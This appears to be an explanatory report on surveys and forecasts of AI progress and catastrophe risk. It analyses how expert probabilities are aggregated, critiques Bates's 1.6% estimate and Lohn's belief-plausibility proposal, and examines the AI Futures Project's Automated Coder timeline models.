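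This calculation works for one person but not necessarily for a group, because the 80% and the year 2050 may come from different people. Consider three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 18% |

Multiplying the medians again gives 40%, but the median overall chance is only 18%. If B and C swapped their answers in the middle column, the first two medians would stay the same, but the median overall chance would rise to 47.5%. Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median avoids this problem. The institute did something similar in Wave 9, when it calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk for each respondent. The median share under rapid progress was 67%, which happens to match the result of dividing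 the medians (10% for AI and 15% for all causes).

### Who replies

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, runs an older survey of AI researchers. Grace (2025) says she has led it four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

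Researchers gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The low response rate makes these shares uncertain. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 41%. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in the 2023 round, which is reassuring, but worried people could still be more likely to reply within every group. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts got its addresses.

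*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme case of selection. The organisers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience a slightly reworded question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40 and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, but the change in wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

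Experts can respond to a survey without giving a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, by 2050 at 60 to 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. A median of the numerical answers would leave out this last group, although their view is also an expert opinion.

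### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042. When the question was when all occupations could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart. That gap is almost three times the change in the first date since 2016, which was 19 years (from 2061 to 2042). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, recommends combining answers to both questions and showing the range of responses.

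The definition of AGI matters just as much. LEAP defines it as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of 103 researchers polled by the website Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI already existed. That poll's definition required only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

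People often change a survey question's wording when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

The Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported the answers to one of its LEAP survey questions as the probability of rapid AI progress, and later corrected its text. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030. The two figures can differ greatly. A forecaster who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, but may think it almost impossible that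 most of the panel will.

Even a clear question can exclude events that seem to qualify. In Wave 9, experts forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

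### Old answers in new reports

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. At the time of the survey, OpenAI's o1 had a METR time horizon of about 40 minutes. More than half a year before the results came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Nobody knows how much the researchers would have changed their answers if asked again at publication, but the median probability of extinction or disempowerment had doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

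News outlets can extend the delay. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* gives 2047 as the year in which researchers expect machines to surpass people at every task, and mentions further down that the survey took place in October 2023. The forecast had already moved to 2042 in the 2024 round.

LEAP publishes faster and surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can separate changes in opinion from changes in who replies. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

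### How the forecasts have turned out

In late 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score any AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

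GPT-5.2 got that score by solving five of only 15 problems. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 58% for its success rate on similar problems. A reader's comment under the institute's post adds that earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score, not underlying ability.

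The institute found in 2025 that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In spring 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR posted a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, with more than seven months of the year left.

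If forecasters are well calibrated, results should be above their median forecast about half the time. The chance of results above the median on all four benchmarks would be one in sixteen if the benchmarks were independent. But the same advances in AI raise scores on all of them, so the four results are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. They still suggest that forecasters underestimated what AI would soon be able to do.

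That conclusion is much harder to extend to the risk of catastrophe, because a panel could underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate the danger. But experts consider rapid progress about five times as dangerous as slow progress over the longer term, so if they also underestimate the chance of rapid progress, their overall probability of catastrophe should be higher.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AGI forecasts have no comparable record. It mentions an older finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to expect AGI in 15 to 25 years regardless of when they are asked. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit that pattern well, since the expected wait until machines can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. This decline shows that researchers changed their minds, but it doesn't show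 that their latest date is right.

Some of LEAP's other forecasts concern nearer dates but will still be hard to score. The median expert predicted that Americans would report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the actual figure long before anyone knows which forecast to compare it with.

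## Single probabilities of AI catastrophe

People who follow the debate about AI often sum up their view as a "p(doom)", a single probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A reader can't tell from the number how someone reached it, and different ways of averaging can turn the same forecasts into very different figures. One well-known essay started from survey answers that seemed to imply a risk of about 19% and ended with a headline figure of 1.6%.

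*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) responds to a question from the Future Fund, a foundation that had offered prizes for arguments that would change its views. The foundation asked how likely AGI, if invented, would be to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The foundation's own estimate was 15%.

### How 19% became 1.6%

Bates adapted a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking how likely each step was, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

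| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gains the means to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

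Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. The respondents' direct estimates of the total risk averaged 23.2%, so the two methods roughly agree.

Bates then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers to get one possible value for the risk. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by converting each probability $p$ to odds of $p/(1-p)$, multiplying all 5,000 odds, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability.

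A single low estimate can greatly reduce a product of probabilities. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%, and even a sixth step with a probability of 100% would not raise it. Bates argues that people overlook this effect and therefore overestimate the risk.

But the effect cannot explain most of the drop to 1.6%. When a simulation draws the steps independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from sampling noise. The simple averages of the six sets of answers multiply to 9.74%, almost exactly the simulation's 9.65%. The 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the odds geometrically at each step, which gives extra weight to answers near 100%. With no new information about AI, the figure fell from 18.7% to about 9.7% because Bates averaged the answers differently, and then to 1.6% because Bates averaged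 the results differently.

### Two equally likely worlds

A simpler case shows which average to use. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, AI is easy to control and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. In the other, it is hard to control and the risk is 30%. The two means are

$$\frac{0.001 + 0.30}{2} \approx 15\%, \qquad \sqrt{0.001 \times 0.30} \approx 1.7\%.$$

(Averaging the odds geometrically, as Bates did, gives 2.0%.)

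Among 2,000 planets in this situation, half of each kind, about one of the 1,000 safer planets would suffer a catastrophe, and so would about 300 of the 1,000 more dangerous ones. That is about 301 out of 2,000, or 15%. The arithmetic mean is therefore the probability of catastrophe for someone who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on.

The geometric mean is the midpoint of the two risks on a logarithmic scale, since 1.7% is about 17 times 0.1% and 30% is about 17 times 1.7%. It depends heavily on the smaller risk. If the risk in the safer world were 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the probability of catastrophe would still be 15%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%.

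Several readers made this objection in comments on the essay. One pointed out that the headline figure of 1.6% conflicts with Bates's own simulation, which gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe.

Bates borrowed the simulation from a study of alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, where the average can mislead because the average number of civilisations is not the probability that any exist. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that none existed. In Bates's simulation each result is already a probability, so the average is the overall probability.

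The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are several forecasters' opinions about the same event. Some commenters thought the geometric mean of odds was a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, though others disputed this. But Bates treats the simulated values as possible worlds and concludes that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%.

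The survey can't support that conclusion, because it measured how much people disagree. One respondent may think survival is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Another may think AI is equally likely to be almost perfectly safe or almost certainly fatal. Both would answer 50%, although they have very different views about which worlds are possible.

### What the simulation assumed

Bates also picked the probability of each step from a random respondent, which ignores the correlation between one person's answers. Suppose one person gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Their estimates of the total risk are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from the two people lowers the average to 2.6%, because most of the combinations include several 10% answers. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem in their model of cyber risk by drawing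 all the factors from the same expert.

The effect was smaller but still large in Bates's data. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers, instead of using the mixtures, raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to about 17.3% and the geometric figure from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

The form of the questions matters even more. Someone who knows nothing about AI and answers 50% to all six questions would end up with a risk of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If the questions were about six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same person would end up with a risk of 98.4%. Multiplying the answers counts only one route to disaster in the first case and only one way to survive in the second. Bates found only one model of AI risk detailed enough to use, so the simulation could not show how much the choice of form matters.

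Bates's broader advice, to find out whether the risk is high or low, does not depend on the 1.6%. An example from the discussion of the essay shows why. Suppose a bad electrician wired half the houses on a street, and each of those has a 50% chance of catching fire in a year, while the others have a 1% chance. A buyer who can't tell them apart faces a 25.5% risk, and an insurer should base the premium on that figure. But the buyer should still find out who did the wiring, because a house with a 1% risk needs no work and one with a 50% risk needs rewiring.

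### Whether a range around a probability adds information

A forecaster might put the risk of AI catastrophe at "15%, but it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 30%". The range makes no difference to a bet that has to be made today, because the chance of winning is 15% even if that figure is an average of two possible risks. Any probability can also be split in many ways. A 10% risk is the same as an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, or an even chance that it is 9.9% or 10.1%.

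The range is useful if it shows how much the estimate might change. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving the precise estimate and then its resilience. A forecaster might say 0.37 and add that another hour of thought would probably double or halve it. Replacing 0.37 with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" would only lose information. *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities* identifies the same idea in the work of the philosopher Amanda Askell, who calls beliefs more or less resilient.

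Two people can give the same probability but revise it differently after seeing the same evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and seen heads half the time will still put the probability of heads at about 50% after three more heads in a row. Someone who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely will also start at 50%, but will raise the estimate to 80% after three heads.

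The resilience of a probability matters when someone can do research before deciding. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. At a 15% risk, the expected loss is $15 million, so the precaution is worth buying. Now suppose research could reveal whether the true risk is 0.1% or 30%, and the two are equally likely. If the risk turned out to be 0.1%, skipping the precaution would save about $4.9 million, so the research is worth up to about $2.5 million. If no research could change the 15% estimate, research would be worth nothing.

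A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster who expects the estimate to rise on average should raise it now. If Lewis's estimate of 0.37 can only double or halve, for example, halving has to be twice as likely as doubling.

Forecasters who give a range should also state what would change their estimate. "Between 5% and 30%" could mean that the forecaster expects their estimate to fall in that range after a month of study, that other experts' estimates fall in that range, or only that the forecaster feels unsure. A government could work out what a month of study is worth only from the first meaning.

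### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. They do not object to the forecasts as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify its reasons to the public, and they argue that nobody can justify a specific probability of extinction from AI.

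The usual justification for a single probability is a record of similar cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and their choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

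Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that many serious risks lack close precedents. Hickman, who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, when some newspapers were still predicting that Russia would not attack. The invasion began on 24 February.

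The example shows that a crowd can make useful estimates from messy evidence. It is weaker support for extinction estimates, because there have been many invasions, this one came with visible troop movements, and the forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right.

A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers can estimate the danger from thousands of small impacts and a well-understood relation between the size of asteroids and how often they strike. AI risk depends on technical progress and political decisions, for which no such relation exists. Carlsmith's six steps are an attempt at a theory, but every number in them is still a judgment. Hickman rightly argues that a rough case for a large risk can matter more to policy than a precise case for a tiny one. This supports paying attention to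 AI risk but does not justify trusting a particular figure.

Forecasters have no precedents or theory to rely on, so their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was 12%, at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters. Months of discussion changed few minds. Hickman sees nothing wrong with this disagreement, since people with different views of the world should give different answers. She also thinks that later changes in the estimates would be informative.

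### Track records for rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1% and so would report a one-in-a-million danger as 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another standard method.

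These numbers are so large because, with an even spread, only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A test of rare events would reveal the error much sooner. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, since the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if they were right. Such errors can therefore be detected in principle, but a forecaster with a good record on dam failures might have no special insight into human extinction, which brings back the problem of finding similar cases.

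Hickman suggests judging people by their forecasts of nearer events in AI. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves may deserve less trust when dismissing its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI milestones can suitably be forecast and that success in predicting some is evidence of skill in predicting others, but they do not think it shows skill in predicting extinction.

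Numerical probabilities can expose inconsistencies in a person's beliefs. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, which the sceptic considers 1% likely. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it imply an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. If the sceptic had said only "negligible" and "more concerned", nobody could have noticed the mistake.

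### An unreliable estimate does not show that the risk is low

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make such forecasts. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which discourages estimates near zero. They acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but leave those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. This is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

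They also say that governments should not restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader's comment under the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a particular policy would raise it. Hickman similarly asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, which only another estimate could answer.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Such estimates are disputed, but the argument holds as long as the true probability is above some threshold, which depends on how burdensome the precautions are.

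Suppose a policy would eliminate the risk of extinction. If it costs 0.1% as much as the harm extinction would cause, it is worth adopting at both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. If it costs 1% as much, it is worth adopting only at 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. The same reader adds that policies should also help if the risk is high, and that cheap measures that do little good might not.

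Policies rarely eliminate a risk, so governments also need to know how much each policy would reduce it. A single probability of catastrophe doesn't contain that information. The probability may also be low because the forecaster expects governments to act. If they used it as a reason to do nothing, it would be too low.

### Separate measures for and against

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes giving two numbers instead of a single probability. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in questions about AI catastrophe.

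His example is a six-sided die of which an observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The observer knows that between one and four of the six sides have a star. If asked for the probability of rolling a star, the observer might say one third, the share among the sides already seen, but this answer doesn't show that half of the die is unknown.

Lohn's method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence. An expert divides a total of 1 into support for a claim ($C$), support against it ($N$) and an uncommitted part for what the expert doesn't know ($I$). Then

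$$\text{belief} = C, \qquad \text{plausibility} = 1 - N = C + I.$$

With 0.2 for catastrophe, 0.3 against and 0.5 uncommitted, belief is 0.2 and plausibility is 0.7. The midpoint is 45%, but so is the midpoint for very different states of knowledge:

| For | Against | Uncommitted | Belief | Plausibility | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 45% |
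| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 45% |

An expert in the top row has nothing left to learn, while an expert in the bottom row has no evidence of danger and very little evidence of safety. An official who heard only "45%" would not know whether to spend money on protection or research.

The midpoint is also only one way to turn these numbers into a probability. Lohn uses $C/(C+N)$, which ignores the uncommitted part and gives 45%, 40% and 0% for the three rows. The bottom row has so little evidence that moving 0.1 from uncommitted to "for" would raise Lohn's probability from 0% to 50%.

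The two numbers can help locate a disagreement. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics might assign 0.4995 against catastrophe and leave 0.5 uncommitted, while the concerned group might assign 0.0015 against and leave 0.998 uncommitted. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence for safety. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs in catastrophe did differ.

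### Problems with belief and plausibility

Probabilities can be tested for calibration, but it is unclear how anyone could check whether a belief of 0.2 is correct. If an expert gives many events a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.7, it is hard to say what would count as a mistake, except perhaps if fewer than 20% or more than 70% of them happened. Lohn accepts that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and says his main aim is clearer communication, not accuracy.

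Plausibility can also be alarming simply because evidence is lacking. A claim with no evidence either way has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. If a newspaper reported only the plausibility of an AI catastrophe, this lack of evidence would look like danger, whereas reporting only the belief would make it look like safety. Lohn expects high plausibility figures to encourage more aggressive policies.

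The most serious difficulty is how to combine experts who disagree. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur, and the result depends heavily on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
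| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

If two experts assign weights of 0.15 and 0.2 to catastrophe and the rest to safety, their combined weight is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for safety. The other 0.29 is conflict, in which one expert supports catastrophe and the other supports safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as uncommitted, which leaves belief at 0.03 and raises plausibility to 0.32.

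Discarding the conflict can produce absurd results. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that sabotage caused an accident, and another is 99% sure that an operator did. Both give the remaining 1% to a software fault. Because that is the only explanation they both allow, Dempster's rule treats it as certain. Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.0001 and leaves the rest uncommitted. This is more sensible, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide what to repair.

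Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but experts on AI risk often rely on the same papers and arguments. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. For the two experts who are 30% reliable, it gives a belief of 0.052 instead of almost 0.08. In practice, experts' evidence partly overlaps, and someone has to judge how much. Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming.

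His practical recommendation avoids most of these problems. Policymakers would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They could publish each expert's three answers without combining them.

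## Forecasts of when AI will automate coding and research

Estimates of the risk from AI depend partly on how soon AI will be able to do most research, including research on AI. The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding at a leading company around the start of 2027 and far surpasses people at almost all mental work by the end of that year. Its staff have since built a more elaborate model and revised their dates several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones.

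### From a trend to a range of dates

The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented a model with three main inputs: how fast METR's time horizon is growing, how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and how much AI speeds up AI research before then.

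The first two inputs are enough to estimate a rough date. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, had a horizon of about 71 minutes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double about 11 times. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, that would take 44 months from Opus 4.6's release, until October 2029.

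The full model replaces calendar time with "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If AI speeds up research, effective compute grows faster and the forecast date becomes earlier. Because nobody knows the right inputs, the model runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run produces one date, and the dates together form a distribution.

The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August:

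| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians are about two years apart, but the last column spans 40 years. Lifland's 90% date is almost 41 years after his median, while his 10% date is less than three years before it. In answers to readers, the AI Futures Project said it expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years. If AI misses the early dates, each further step would take longer, and the same uncertainty would cover more years.

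### Why 2027 was not the median

When a forecast's probability distribution is lopsided, the most likely year and the median year can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives an Automated Coder a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, although the forecaster thinks the Automated Coder probably won't arrive then. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

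The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the group's old most likely year with a newer median, or with the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ a lot from the median of the simulated dates. Some newspapers also mistook a date based on Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view. Such comparisons can exaggerate a change in a forecaster's views or suggest one that never happened.

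A scenario's date can differ from its writers' median forecasts. *AI 2027* followed one path in detail, which required definite dates. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. (By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.) The year in the title was earlier than both medians, but most people who saw only the title could not have known that.

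### One parameter, two decades

The estimate of October 2029 assumed that every doubling takes four months. If each doubling instead takes $r$ times as long as the one before, and the first takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$T = d\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

months. (For $r = 1$, this is simply $dn$.) With $d = 4$ and $n = 11$, counting from February 2026, small changes in $r$ have large effects:

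| Each doubling takes | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 18 | August 2027 |
| 10% less | 27 | May 2028 |
| The same | 44 | October 2029 |
| 10% more | 74 | April 2032 |

The AI Futures model has a similar parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", though it applies to effective compute instead of months. There is little data to estimate this parameter, which according to METR can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives almost the same range and uses this sensitivity as a reason to build a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. The simpler model is easier to understand, but its date of 2032 also depends on assumptions about how growth will continue.

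There is a good argument that the doubling time of AI time horizons will eventually get shorter. An AI that could do everything people can do wouldn't start to fail at any task length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point. But the argument doesn't establish when, and a forecast for the next three years depends on the timing.

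Past data are also consistent with very different forecasts. One analyst refitted METR's January results with four curves: steady exponential growth, two kinds of faster growth, and growth that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, and their predicted chances of success were equally accurate. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually passed any length. A METR researcher objected that results going back to 2019 would rule out some of the curves. The analyst added those results and again found little difference in fit, though none of the smooth curves could easily match a visible bend in the trend.

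The blogger titotal criticized the original *AI 2027* timeline model on similar grounds in 2025. One of its variants assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last, and titotal objected that this makes the starting point hardly matter. If the first doubling takes $d = 4$ months and each later one takes $r = 0.9$ times as long as the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only $d/(1-r) = 40$ months. Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter adds ten doublings but delays the forecast date by only eight months, from May 2028 to about January 2029. This variant's forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on METR's measurements.

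In its replies, the group accepted some corrections but defended the forecast as the best available and invited critics to produce a better one. It also pointed out that the corrected model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, still gave about a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. That is a fair reason to take 2027 seriously, but it doesn't answer the objection to the curve, because those percentages come from the same model. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

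### What changed in each revision

The group's dates have moved for several reasons, and the milestone has changed too:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
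| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Much of the move to later dates by January 2026 came from the new model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did. The two models differed largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate all coding.

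New data played a larger part in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added METR's larger task suite and results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the measured trend's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a judgment, since nobody has measured that requirement. In the steady-growth calculation, the faster doubling brings the date forward by 19 months and the lower requirement by another six.

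In August the group changed the model again. Its staff no longer wanted to rely only on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need or even whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, which gives

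$$t = d \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_0 - 1},$$

where $U_0$ is today's uplift, $U_{\text{AC}}$ the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and $d$ the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and 5 months, so $t$ is 21 months and the date is May 2028.

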